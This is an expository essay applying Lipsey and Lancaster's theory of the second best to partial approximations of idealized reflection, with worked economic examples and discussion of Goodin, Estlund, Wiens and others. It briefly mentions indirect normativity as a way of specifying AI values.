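# The theory of the second best and partial approximation of idealized reflection

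## Idealized reflection and what it means to approximate it

Idealized reflection is thinking under conditions better than any real thinker has, such as full information, no bias and unlimited time. Many philosophers hold that what a person should value, or what a state may rightly demand of its citizens, depends on what those people would conclude after such reflection. Since nobody can reflect this way, anyone applying this standard has to approximate it, perhaps with more information than usual or a longer discussion, while the other weaknesses of human thinking remain.

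The theorem of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, implies that when one condition of an economic optimum cannot hold, meeting more of the others may do harm. This is a reason to doubt that each improvement in reflection is a step towards the right answer. Whether anything similar is true of reflection depends on what the ideal conditions are and on what counts as harm.

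### What the ideal is for

The simplest use concerns a person's own good. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that the two of them are incompatible. Getting what she wants will not benefit her, which is a problem for subjectivists, who hold that a person's own desires make things good for her. Subjectivists usually respond by appealing to the desires she would have if she understood her options properly. Sobel names Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. On these accounts a person can be wrong about her own good, but the standard of error still comes from her own psychology.

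Political philosophers idealize for a related reason. Actual consent to government is rare, and people sometimes give it out of ignorance or fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Immanuel Kant accepted David Hume's objection that states have often begun in violence, so he turned the social contract into a thought experiment in which a law passes the test if all individuals could have consented to it. The political theorist Joshua Cohen, quoted in David Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, holds that a decision is democratically legitimate if and only if equals would agree to it after freely reasoning through the alternatives.

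The most ambitious use concerns what humanity as a whole should aim at. Here the literature brings in artificial intelligence, because someone who builds a powerful AI system must somehow specify what it should pursue. One answer is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity". Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as specifying the system's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, defines the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The writer uses this definition because they have no way to write down the underlying preferences. Coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew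 more and thought better, belongs to the same family, as does the proposal that humanity hold a "long reflection" before it does anything irreversible.

### The conditions of reflection

Theories disagree about what makes reflection ideal, but six conditions recur: information, a vivid grasp of the facts, reasoning power and time, freedom from bias, consistency, and an equal and uncoerced voice for everyone who takes part. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge whose reactions settle what is right, meets most of them. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake and no distorting passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Nir Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's admission that any plausible account of such an observer "will be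 a partial description of God." Firth's list leaves out equal voice, which a parliament would need but a single judge does not.

Having information about an experience is different from grasping it vividly, though the two are easily confused. A patient can know the exact survival rate of an operation without knowing what the recovery feels like, and someone who has been through the recovery may never have looked up the rate. Sidgwick asked for both when he wrote of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". As Sobel notes, Bernard Williams required only that the person hold no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. So two theorists can disagree about whether the same improved thinker still falls short of the ideal.

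Giving a jury more time adds nothing to the evidence it has heard. Freedom from bias does not bring knowledge either, and can even reduce it. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts cannot favour a friend, but also cannot see that the odd phrasing in one of them comes from a student writing in a second language. Consistency is perhaps the easiest of the six to improve alone, since a person who notices that two of her opinions conflict can restore consistency by giving up the true one.

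Equal voice is the condition that the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) did most to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as inclusive critical discussion, free of social and economic pressures, in which people treat one another as equals and try to reach an understanding. Habermas found the ideal in the salons of bourgeois Europe, which probably never fully lived up to it. A town meeting can move much closer to this ideal by giving every resident the same time to speak, even if they all remain as badly informed as before.

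Because the conditions can vary independently, one can approximate idealized reflection partially, by improving some of them and leaving the others as they are. The natural comparison is with ordinary deliberation, the thinking that people and institutions do now. It already meets each condition to some degree, and its faults have had a long time to adjust to one another.

On Ben-Moshe's reading, Adam Smith's moral theory contains an example of a partial approximation. Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves by imagining an "impartial spectator", a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter, whom they construct from their dealings with real people. Ben-Moshe distinguishes two stages in this process. At the first, the spectator corrects false information and restrains self-interest but keeps his society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, such a spectator may be better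 informed and less selfish than the ordinary slaveholder and still have no objection to slavery, because he weighs the interests of "all concerned" with perfect fairness but counts only slaveholders among them. A second stage is needed before "all concerned" includes everyone the action affects.

### Reflection that someone specifies and reflection that people hold

"What we would conclude after reflection" can refer to the result of a procedure that nobody ever goes through. Someone specifies the thinker, the conditions and perhaps a stopping point, then infers or computes the result. Firth's observer and Kant's contract are examples. A more detailed specification might start from a computer model of one human brain, place it in a simulated setting with vast resources, and adopt whatever values the model arrives at. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a specification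 in this spirit. To Christiano's knowledge, it was the first precise specification of such a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he denied that it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

People can also deliberate under improved conditions, as a jury does when the court shields it from outside pressure. Imagined and actual reflection have different weaknesses. A specification of an imagined thinker can stipulate unlimited time and no fatigue, but an ordinary person, or a program that ordinary people wrote, has to work out what that thinker would say. A prejudiced man who asks himself what he would think without his prejudice will use the prejudice in answering. Actual deliberation avoids this guesswork because the participants report their conclusion, but its conditions cannot simply be stipulated. The participants get tired and have careers to protect,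 and the world changes while they talk.

Both kinds can be partial approximations. A specification may include complete information but omit bias, just as a real committee may get a larger research budget but no new members. Evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other, so writers who move between them tend to need an extra premise. Cohen, for example, defines legitimacy by an ideal deliberation and also says that real institutions should "mirror" that deliberation as far as possible. Estlund points out that together these imply that actual procedures which mirror the ideal will tend to produce the same results, though not always. This is a claim about how real groups behave, and it could be false, since the definition of the ideal does not guarantee it.

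### Worse by what measure?

To say that a partial approximation left people worse off than ordinary deliberation would have, we need a standard for ranking the two results. At least four are available.

Moral realists can appeal to a truth that does not depend on anyone's reflection. Estlund attributes a political version of this view to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for whom a properly conducted vote discovers what the common good requires and a mistaken outcome has no legitimacy. Utilitarians who judge laws by the happiness they produce also rely on facts that no procedure creates. Estlund himself takes a middle position, on which a decision can be legitimate and wrong, but its legitimacy comes partly from the procedure's tendency to get things right. Judged against an independent truth, idealized reflection is a means of finding the right answer, and even fully ideal reflection might give the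 wrong one.

Ideal observer theorists and most subjectivists about a person's good use the verdict of fully ideal reflection as the standard instead. On Estlund's interpretation, so does Cohen, for whom the result of ideal deliberation is a standard that actual deliberation can fail to meet. On this view, a partial approximation does worse than ordinary deliberation if the ideal thinker would rank the option it picks below the one ordinary deliberation picks.

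A third possibility is to judge by people's present values. Donald Hubin, whose position Sobel discusses, gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires, the things she wants for their own sake. If she gets something and is disappointed, that is a sign she never intrinsically desired it. On this view, reflection is useful as long as it helps her find the means to what she cares about. If a year of intense seminars leaves a devoted father indifferent to his children, he has lost something by this standard, even if the seminars were run well and he is content with the change. Someone who trusts ideal reflection would have to allow that he may have learned something.

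Finally, Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) bases legitimacy on fair procedure. It argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, where epistemic fairness concerns how people's claims to knowledge are treated. It uses no separate standard for good outcomes. On such a view, an improvement backfires when it makes the process less fair, and a fair process cannot produce an illegitimate result. Estlund objects that fairness alone asks too little, because a community could satisfy it by deliberating, collecting every option that at least one citizen still supported, and flipping a coin. Defenders of democratic procedure answer that only democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Daniel Viehoff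 and Niko Kolodny, among others.

What counts as better reflection depends on whether the standard is an independent truth or the ideal verdict. Enoch (2005), in a passage of *Why idealize?* that Sobel quotes, illustrates this with a watch. Charging its battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no such reason to charge the battery. Enoch concludes that philosophers who let our responses determine what is good have lost the natural reason for improving those responses, though he exempts theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value.

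Sobel replies that reflection can still be accurate or inaccurate about what the options are like. He compares reflection to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can see why these precautions help without knowing her favourite in advance. A desire that rests on a false picture of a marriage is, in a sense, not a desire for that marriage. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

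Sobel's reply seems to explain why someone would want information and a vivid imagination, but it is less clear that it applies to meeting only some of the ideal conditions. If the ideal verdict defines the good, then, as Ben-Moshe says of ideal observers, people who are not under the ideal conditions have no authority to set the standard. Meeting four conditions out of six would not give them partial authority. A partly improved thinker's conclusion can at most be evidence of what the fully ideal thinker would say, and it is good evidence only if there is some reason to expect the two to agree. A realist can sometimes check whether rested judges make fewer mistakes where the truth is known, and then trust rested judges elsewhere, but nobody has ever seen an ideal verdict to check against. There might also be several ideal verdicts. If the order in which a person learns things affects what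 she ends up valuing, two fully informed versions of her could disagree, and the same improvement could bring her closer to one and further from the other.

### A committee with more evidence

Suppose a town committee has to decide which of two districts gets a new clinic. Most members look down on the people who live by the harbour, though they would deny it. They normally work from two pages of figures showing each district's population and its distance from the nearest hospital. Both figures favour the harbour, and two pages give the members little material for arguing otherwise.

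This year the council sends them four hundred pages of illness rates, records of missed appointments, police reports and letters from doctors. All of it is true and most of it is relevant. In terms of information, the committee is now much closer to ideal reflection than it was. The case for the harbour may be strong enough to overwhelm the members' feelings about the place. Or the members may find respectable grounds for a decision they already leaned towards out of dislike, which the two pages could never have supported.

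A realist will ask whether the clinic went where justice required, and an ideal observer theorist will ask whether the same people would have put it there if they had been fully informed and unprejudiced. A proceduralist will ask whether the harbour got a fair hearing, which extra pages do not guarantee. Judging the decision by the members' present values is difficult because someone must first decide whether their contempt for the harbour is one of those values or a distortion of them. But under any of these standards, the committee has improved one condition of reflection and left another unchanged. Is its decision now likely to be better or worse than the one it would have made with two pages?

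## The Lipsey–Lancaster theorem

The town committee's predicament resembles one that economists faced in the 1950s. They could prove that a perfectly competitive economy, in which nobody has the power to set prices and everyone pays for the costs they cause, allocates goods Pareto efficiently, meaning that no one can gain unless someone else loses. But no actual economy meets the assumptions of this proof. A natural response was to make one industry after another as competitive as possible, but Lipsey and Lancaster proved that each such reform does not necessarily bring the economy nearer to the ideal or leave people better off.

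Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that the idea came to him while he was reading an article on customs unions. Economists working on different problems kept finding the same result without noticing how general it was. Lancaster had had a similar thought while reading Paul Samuelson, and he wrote out a proof the same afternoon. Vilfredo Pareto and Samuelson had already observed that when some of the conditions for an optimum fail, there is no presumption that meeting the others will help. James Meade had also worked through several such problems at length. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster 1973, a reprint of their 1956 article) describes his treatment as detailed case studies that did not aim at a general theory.

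### A monopoly that pollutes

Suppose a single firm makes all the paint in a town. If it makes Q tins a day, it can sell them for P = 100 − Q each. Each tin costs the firm 20 to make and does 30 worth of damage to the river, for which the firm pays nothing. Welfare is the value of the tins to their buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage. The keenest buyer values a tin at nearly 100 and the Qth buyer values one at 100 − Q, so Q tins are worth 100Q − Q²/2 in total. Subtracting 50 per tin leaves 50Q − Q²/2, which reaches its maximum of 1,250 at Q = 50.

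As a monopoly, the firm limits how much paint it makes to keep the price up, but it also has a reason to make too much because it ignores its pollution of the river. If the town does nothing, the firm maximizes its profit by making 40 tins and charging 60 for each, and welfare is 1,200, only 50 below the best possible. The town could bring in competitors, who would drive the price down to the private cost of 20. It could also charge a pollution tax of 30 per tin and spend the proceeds on its residents.

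| What the town does | Tins a day | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Brings in competition | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Taxes the pollution | 25 | 75 | 937.5 |
| Does both | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

Either reform alone leaves the town worse off than no reform. The two faults offset each other, because the monopoly's low output incidentally protects the river and competition removes that protection. Competition makes the town 400 worse off if nobody pays for the pollution and 312.5 better off if somebody does, so the value of competition depends on whether the pollution is paid for.

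If the town cannot break up the monopoly, it can still choose its tax. A monopolist that pays a tax of t per tin makes (80 − t)/2 tins, which comes to 50 when t is −20. So the town should pay the polluter 20 per tin, even though polluters pay under the ideal rule. This subsidy raises welfare to its maximum of 1,250. If the town can control the price but cannot charge for pollution, it should hold the price at 50, well above the competitive price. Both policies are countervailing deviations, meaning deliberate departures from an ideal rule that offset an existing departure.

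These results depend on the size of the damage. If each tin did only 10 worth of harm, competition alone would raise welfare from 2,000 to 2,400. Competition without a tax raises welfare when the damage is below 20 per tin and lowers it when the damage is above 20. An official who knew that the firm was a polluting monopoly, but not how much damage each tin did, could not say whether to let competitors in.

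### The proof

Lipsey and Lancaster considered an economy with any number of goods. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) reconstructs their proof step by step. Let x1, …, xn be the quantities of the n goods, and let F(x1, …, xn) be the welfare they produce together. The economy can make the combinations that satisfy G(x1, …, xn) = 0. Let F_i be the welfare that a little more of good i would add, and G_i the productive capacity it would use up.

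At the best attainable combination, F_i = λG_i for every good, where λ is the welfare that one more unit of capacity would yield. If this failed for some good, the economy could gain by moving capacity towards it or away from it. Dividing each equation by the one for good n gets rid of λ and leaves

F_i/F_n = G_i/G_n.

In words, the rate at which people would willingly swap good i for good n equals the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other. There is one such equation for each good other than n, and these equations are the optimum conditions in the theorem.

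A story from Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, gives the symbols some content. An economy produces apples at $3 a pound, bananas at $1 a pound and coconuts at $1.50 each. Apples and bananas sell at cost, but a monopolist charges $3 for a coconut. At these prices people buy coconuts until one more is worth as much to them as another pound of apples, although the economy could make two coconuts with the resources that go into a pound of apples. If coconuts are good 1 and apples are good n, then F1/Fn is 1 while G1/Gn is only ½. Lipsey and Lancaster represent any such distortion by an added constraint,

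F1/Fn = k·G1/Gn, with k some number other than 1.

For the coconuts, k is 2. Bananas and apples are still in the ideal relation to each other. Nothing prevents them from staying in it, but should they?

To find out, one maximizes F again with both constraints in force. In the standard method, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange invented, this means looking for the point at which

F − βG − μ(F1/Fn − k·G1/Gn)

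stops changing as any of the quantities changes. Here β plays the part that λ played before, and μ measures how much welfare depends on the distortion. The result for each good is

F_i − βG_i − μH_i = 0,

where H_i is the rate at which a little more of good i shifts the expression in the brackets. Dividing by the equation for good n as before gives

F_i/F_n = (G_i/G_n) × [1 + μH_i/(βG_i)] / [1 + μH_n/(βG_n)].

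The first part is the ideal condition. It still holds for good i only if the term in square brackets equals 1, and in general there is no reason to expect that. Since the distortion makes the best attainable outcome worse, μ is not zero.

In the ideal economy, another pound of bananas matters in two ways: people eat it, and it uses up capacity. Once there is a coconut monopoly, it also matters because it changes how much people want coconuts. Suppose people treat bananas as a substitute for coconuts. Raising the price of bananas slightly above cost does almost no harm, because the last pound anyone buys is worth about what it cost to grow. But everyone who switches back to coconuts gets something worth $3 that cost $1.50 to produce. So bananas should be priced somewhat higher than in the ideal economy.

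Whether the second-best price is above or below the ideal one depends on such details. Lipsey gives the case of a small country that makes one good, does not tax it, and imports two others, one of which carries a fixed duty. Suppose the country makes bread and the fixed duty is on coffee. People then eat too much bread and drink too little coffee. If the other import is butter, which people eat with bread, the best duty on it is higher than the duty on coffee, because expensive butter discourages people from eating bread. If the other import is coffee filters, the best duty is below zero, because a subsidy on filters encourages people to drink coffee. If the other import is a substitute for both bread and coffee, the best duty is between zero and the duty on coffee. Under Lipsey's welfare formula for people who spend a third of their income on each good, the best duty on the other import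 is 20 per cent when the duty on coffee is 50 per cent.

Free trade in the other import would satisfy more of the ideal conditions, but in this last case it would lower welfare, by less than half of one per cent. In the paint example, introducing competition reduced the town's welfare by a third. The proof shows that a difference can exist but not how large it is, so anyone drawing practical conclusions has to estimate the size in each case. This is one reason why *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, treats the theory as useful on a blackboard but incapable of advancing the analysis of public issues. Lipsey partly agrees. He writes that he and Lancaster always thought second-best optima too complicated to guide policy, and that they wanted to warn against applying first-best rules piecemeal.

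### The departure claim and the backfire claim

Lipsey and Lancaster drew two conclusions, both on page 12 of their article. The first is the departure claim: when one ideal condition fails, the best remaining option may also depart from the others. In their own words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The other is the backfire claim, that meeting more of the ideal conditions, but not all, can be worse than meeting fewer. Wiens calls it the theorem's negative corollary and paraphrases it as follows. When at least one condition remains unmet, we cannot determine in advance whether meeting more of the others would improve on the status quo. (Some economists, notably Yew-Kwang Ng in his theory of the "third best", think that this sort of ignorance is itself a reason to stick to the ideal rules.)

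The two claims are easy to confuse because the departure claim implies the backfire claim. If the best attainable option breaks a rule that it could have kept, then keeping the rule must lead to something worse. But a reform can backfire even when the best attainable option keeps every rule it can. Suppose a committee cannot get rid of its bias but can have more information and more time. More information alone makes its decisions worse because the members skim, and more time alone makes them worse because the members spend it arguing. With both, they decide better than before. The best attainable arrangement therefore follows the ideal in both information and time, even though either change alone backfires.

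The starting point therefore matters a good deal for someone trying to improve on ordinary deliberation. The departure claim compares the closest approximation to the ideal with the best attainable option. Ordinary deliberation might be far worse than both, in which case approximating the ideal could still be a large improvement. The paint factory's town lost by its reforms partly because it happened to start at 1,200 out of a possible 1,250.

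The departure claim is often misread as saying that the second best has to differ from the ideal in every respect. Lipsey and Lancaster are partly to blame, because on the same page they also wrote that a second-best optimum is achieved "only by departing from all other optimum conditions", which Wiens points out is more than they proved. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, find the misreading in the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who takes the original theorem to mean that the second best is "necessarily not" like the first best, and offers his own "not necessarily" as a weaker and more general version. But the original theorem supports only "not necessarily". It shows that we can't validly infer that the remaining conditions should hold, and leaves open whether they should.

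They make the same complaint about Geoffrey Brennan, who wrote that the feasible best "will in general" violate all the conditions. The complaint seems less fair here, because if "in general" means "except in special cases", Brennan's sentence is close to what economists believe, and the dispute is about how special the exceptions are.

The conditions concern rates of exchange between goods, not the amounts of each, so they are narrower than "every respect" suggests. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, stresses that Lipsey and Lancaster do not show that the best attainable state must differ from the ideal in the amount of every good. The subsidized paint monopoly, for example, makes as many tins as the ideal industry would. The "second best" is the best outcome that remains once a condition has failed, and Wiens observes that it could be the forty-seventh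 best of all conceivable outcomes.

### Separability

The exceptions arise when goods do not affect one another's value or cost. The term H_i, which disturbs the ideal conditions, consists of such effects:

H_i = (F_n·F_1i − F_1·F_ni)/F_n² − k(G_n·G_1i − G_1·G_ni)/G_n².

F_1i is how much the value of another coconut changes when people have a few more bananas, F_ni is the same for another pound of apples, and the terms in G are the corresponding effects on costs. If welfare is separable, each good's contribution is independent of the quantities of the others, and total welfare is a sum V1(x1) + … + Vn(xn). If costs are separable too, then F_1i, F_ni, G_1i and G_ni are all zero for bananas and every other good outside the distorted pair. H_i is then zero, F_i = βG_i as in the ideal, and these goods keep their ideal proportions to one another. If each further pound of apples also adds the same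 value and uses the same capacity as the last, H_n is zero as well, and the coconut monopoly disturbs only coconuts.

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston made this point against Lipsey and Lancaster in 1965, and later economists worked out the exact conditions. According to Wiens's summary of their work, the second-best conditions match the first-best ones if and only if both F and G meet certain separability requirements. Lipsey accepts the mathematics but does not think it narrows the theorem much. He and Lancaster had meant to rule out separability by assuming that everything in the economy depends on everything else, and fifty years later he knew of few, if any, empirical demonstrations of separability. One requirement he mentions is that people spend the same amount on a good whatever its price, which is true of few goods.

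An economy has thousands of products, and it would be surprising if they did not affect one another. Reflection has only a handful of conditions, so separability is less implausible there, but it has to be checked case by case. Hammerton and Patra illustrate the difference between separable and non-separable cases with a medical example adapted from David Estlund. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs a rub for one and drops for the other, and if the pharmacy is out of drops, she should still use the rub. Another patient takes one pill for a heart condition and a second to relieve the first pill's debilitating side effects. If the second pill is out of stock, taking the first alone may be a bad idea.

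Even when separability holds, getting closer to the ideal need not be better. Schwarz imagines a feature whose ideal value is 7, in a situation where only values below 6 are attainable. The best of these may be 2. For closer to always be better, each feature's contribution must also rise steadily, so that more of the feature is always better than less. Schwarz thinks this condition is defensible for basic goods, the things that are valuable in themselves, and concludes that the best attainable state may then be the one closest to the ideal, if closeness is measured in basic goods.

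Applied to reflection, the two assumptions together rule out the backfire claim. If information, time and freedom from bias each contribute separately to the quality of a decision, and more of each is always better, then improving one of them can only improve the decision. Anyone who holds that a partial approximation can leave us worse off than ordinary deliberation must therefore show that the conditions interact or that more of one is sometimes worse in itself, and a general reference to Lipsey and Lancaster is not enough to show either.

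### Freedom, equality and security

The theorem concerns maximization, and goods and prices enter only through Lipsey and Lancaster's interpretation of it. This allowed Wiens (2019) to apply it to political values. Wiens scores possible societies from 0 to 1 on freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s), and takes the overall value of a society to be F = e·f·s, so a society that entirely lacks one of them has a value of 0. The three compete, subject to the constraint f + e²s² = 1. The best society has f ≈ 0.67 and e = s ≈ 0.76.

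We can describe this ideal by the level of each value or by the balance between values. The ideal balance of freedom and security is f/s = 2se², and that of freedom and equality is f/e = 2es². Wiens compares two ways of falling short. In the first, society has to give freedom twice its ideal weight relative to security, so that f/s = 4se². The best remaining societies have f = 0.8 and e·s ≈ 0.45, and they also depart from the ideal balance of freedom and equality. In the second, equality cannot exceed 0.6. Freedom then stays at 0.67 and security rises to about 0.96. The ratio f/s falls from about 0.88 to about 0.69, but f/s = 2se² still holds because the right-hand side includes equality. Wiens concludes that the theorem's warning applies only to a constraint on the balance between two values, and that a cap on one value calls for just the adjustments one would expect.

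The conclusion is right, but this model illustrates it poorly, because equality and security enter both the value of a society and the limit on it only as a product. Both balance equations simplify to f = 2e²s², so a society that violates one also violates the other, although Wiens says that nothing prevents it from satisfying the second. Because only the product matters, security makes up the whole loss when equality is capped, and the value of the society is 0.385 with or without the cap.

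Changing the limit to f + e² + s² = 1 fixes the model. The ideal is then 0.5 for each value, and the two balances, f = 2s² and f = 2e², are separate requirements. If society is limited to f = 4s², keeping f = 2e² gives a total value of 0.1154. The best available option is f = 0.6, e = 0.5 and s ≈ 0.39, which breaks the second balance but raises the total to 0.1162, an improvement of less than one per cent. If instead equality is capped at 0.4, the best option is f = 0.56 and s ≈ 0.53, which satisfies f = 2s² as the ideal does.

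The difference follows from the proof. A cap on equality adds a term to the problem that contains only e, so the conditions for freedom and security do not change. A constraint on a balance adds a term that contains several of the values, so changing any of them also affects the constraint.

### What kind of constraint is a bias?

Applying the theorem to the committee with the four hundred pages takes care, because the conditions of reflection are not obviously the sort it covers. Wiens distinguishes between the conditions that a theorist assumes, such as the absence of monopoly and pollution, and the conditions that she derives, such as the equality of exchange rates. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof is about the derived ones. The paint factory violates two assumptions, and we can see the backfire directly from its figures, without the theorem. Full information and freedom from bias resemble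 assumptions too, since they describe the process that is supposed to yield the right verdict, and nobody derives them from a prior account of the best verdict. So the fact that real people are biased does not establish that the theorem of the second best applies to their reflection.

The theorem can apply to a related problem. A real committee has to divide a fixed number of evenings and a fixed budget among gathering evidence, discussing it and checking its own prejudices. We can treat the amounts of these activities as x1, …, xn and the quality of the decision as F. Competition for resources matters here because Schwarz thinks the proof requires the quantities to trade off against one another, and with unlimited time they would not.

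An irremovable bias could then be a cap, like the cap on equality. Perhaps the members can become more impartial through effort, but only up to a point, after which further self-examination achieves nothing. The committee should spend the time it saves on other things, and the rule for dividing effort between evidence and discussion stays as it was in the ideal. Tiredness and a poor memory also seem to be caps.

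But prejudice usually favours one side. Suppose that the members always check a claim in the harbour's favour twice as thoroughly as a claim against it, however many evenings they have. This fixed proportion resembles the coconut monopoly with k equal to 2. The best division of the remaining effort will then generally differ from the ideal one. The clerk who prepares the papers might do better to search for evidence unevenly, since the members will not check both sides equally.

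A third possibility is that the bias merely makes good judgment take more effort. In the version of the freedom model with this kind of change, the limit becomes f + 2e²s² = 1, and the best society has the same freedom but less equality and security, about 0.64 of each. This is unsurprising, since equality and security have become harder to achieve. Similarly, a committee whose members need longer to think fairly about the harbour would do less fair thinking in the same number of evenings.

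In all three models, more evidence cannot harm the committee if everything else stays the same. In F = e·f·s, increasing one factor always adds value as long as the others are above zero. A skewed balance changes how the committee should spend its effort, which is the departure claim. The backfire claim requires information to go from helping to harming as the bias grows, as competition did once each tin of paint caused more than 20 worth of damage. Whether this happens depends on what biased people do with the pages. If they discount everything about the harbour by half, more evidence should still move them in the right direction, only more slowly. If they search the pages for excuses, as the committee might, more evidence can do harm.

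## Goodin and the inference from closer to better

People who want to improve a committee usually picture a good one, well informed, impartial and unhurried, and count a change as an improvement if it makes the real committee more like it. This is approximation reasoning, which infers that an option is better because it resembles the ideal more closely. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is not stated in terms of resemblance, but political philosophers have used it to argue against approximation reasoning, and much of the later dispute starts from Robert Goodin's version of that argument.

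Goodin's *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995) concerns societies that hold several ideals at once, such as liberty, equality, fraternity and material prosperity. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A society typically cannot achieve all its ideals fully and at the same time.
2. It therefore has to choose among options that each fall short of some ideal.
3. How good an option is depends on which ideals it achieves and how they affect one another, as well as on how many it achieves.
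4. So implementing more of the ideals, or implementing each to a greater degree, is not necessarily better, and the best attainable option need not look much like the ideal.

The first premise doesn't require the ideals to conflict by their nature, only that circumstances prevent them from being realized together and that nobody can change those circumstances soon. For the third premise, Goodin draws on Roy Pateman's account of the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, whose fighters travelled without a change of clothes because sympathizers in the next village would swap clean ones for dirty ones. Pateman remarks that villagers could be happy to let others take their clothes only while they had few of them; a richer village might therefore have been less fraternal.

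More of each ideal may not be better, even though economists define a good as something of which more is better. Goodin argues that this definition applies to goals themselves, whereas the conditions people try to implement are usually means to those goals.

### Two cars and a glass of wine

Suppose a buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, and the dealer has only a year-old black Mercedes and a new silver Ford. The Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features and the Mercedes shares none, but most people who want a Rolls-Royce would still take the Mercedes. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, retells the story with a week-old black Jaguar and a new silver Toyota, and calls the Toyota buyer's mistake "suboptimization", which means choosing the best option on only some of the dimensions that matter.

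This mistake doesn't require the features to interact. Suppose the buyer gives 10 points to a Rolls-Royce, 8 to a Mercedes and 2 to a Ford, and adds 2 if the car is new and 1 if it is silver. The new silver Rolls-Royce scores 13, the Mercedes, which is neither new nor silver, scores 8, and the new silver Ford scores 5. The score is a sum, so it is separable and the theorem of the second best gives no reason to worry. Counting features still misleads the buyer, because it gives silver paint the same weight as luxury.

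In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, all the guests at a party prefer red wine to white, but there is not enough red to go round. They like white well enough, but nobody wants to drink a mixture of the two, even though it is more like red wine than white wine is. Adding red to white therefore brings the wine closer to the ideal but makes it worse. Better weights would not help here, since only one feature matters, the proportion of red in the glass.

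Goodin also borrows a case from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. As Margalit describes it, the Catholic Church regards the life of a nun as the ideal life for a woman but accepts that most women cannot live it. The second-best life is motherhood, which gives up celibacy altogether, and a nun who took a lax view of celibacy would be doing worse. This illustrates the departure claim, since the best remaining option abandons rules that the lax nun would partly keep.

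None of this implies that approximating an ideal always fails. Goodin describes the theory as "cautionary rather than condemnatory" and says that whether the second best resembles the first depends on "boring empirical facts". He also makes an exception for choices with a single criterion, where the second-best option must be the one most similar to the best on that criterion. The wine example fits this exception if the criterion is how much the guests enjoy the drink, because the white wine is then closer to the ideal than the mixture is. It seems to be a counterexample only if the criterion is the proportion of red. So the exception holds when the criterion is what people value, but can fail when it is a visible sign of what they value.

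### Surface attributes

Goodin concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that problems of the second best arise particularly when we describe options by their surface attributes instead of the underlying sources of their value. "Rolls-Royce" is a surface attribute, and the buyer presumably wants luxury. People usually describe political ideals this way too, saying that they want a liberal democracy with a market economy, a welfare safety net and open borders. Goodin adds that the problems also arise when we describe options by their underlying values, unless those values are independent of one another.

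Decision analysts, who build mathematical models for choosing between options with several attributes, can guarantee that goals are independent by adding new ones. If two goals seem to interact, they treat this as a sign that another goal is missing from the list, add it, and go on summing the values. Goodin points out that this rules out interaction by definition. It is still a legitimate way to describe a choice, but the added goal may be one that nobody can pursue separately.

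In *The Problem of the Second Best*, Räikkä (2000) examines how the theorem depends on descriptions. Suppose an official believes that the most effective way to achieve social justice is to promote civil liberties and build a welfare safety net. While both policies are available, it seems not to matter whether we tell her to do those two things or to promote justice in the most effective way. But if the money for the safety net runs out, she could follow the first instruction only by promoting civil liberties, whereas to follow the second she would have to ask again what justice requires, and the answer might be a policy nobody had considered.

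Sorting surface attributes from underlying values can be controversial. Most people would probably treat socialism as a means to something else, but Räikkä notes that some think it has value in itself.

### Estlund's Superset principle

David Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2019) criticizes approximation without relying on Lipsey and Lancaster. To infer "better" from "closer", people would need a principle that Estlund calls Superset. Let S be a set of conditions that is valuable when all of them hold. According to Superset, if one selection from S contains everything in another and something more, satisfying the larger selection is always better. The smaller selection may be empty, and the larger one may be S itself. Estlund claims that it is a fallacy to infer Superset from the fact that each condition contributes to the value of the whole.

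His counterexample is a patient prescribed a heart pill and a second pill for the first one's side effects. Superset implies that taking either pill alone is better than taking neither, but this need not be true of either one.

Superset ranks two options only when one has all the ideal features of the other and more, so its rankings depend on how we list the features. If the ideal car is new, silver and a Rolls-Royce, the Toyota has two of the features and the Jaguar has none, so Superset wrongly ranks the Toyota higher. If we instead list what the buyer values, and the ideal car is new, silver and luxurious, the Toyota has the first two features and the Jaguar has only the third. Superset then ranks neither car above the other, which avoids the mistake but leaves open which car is better.

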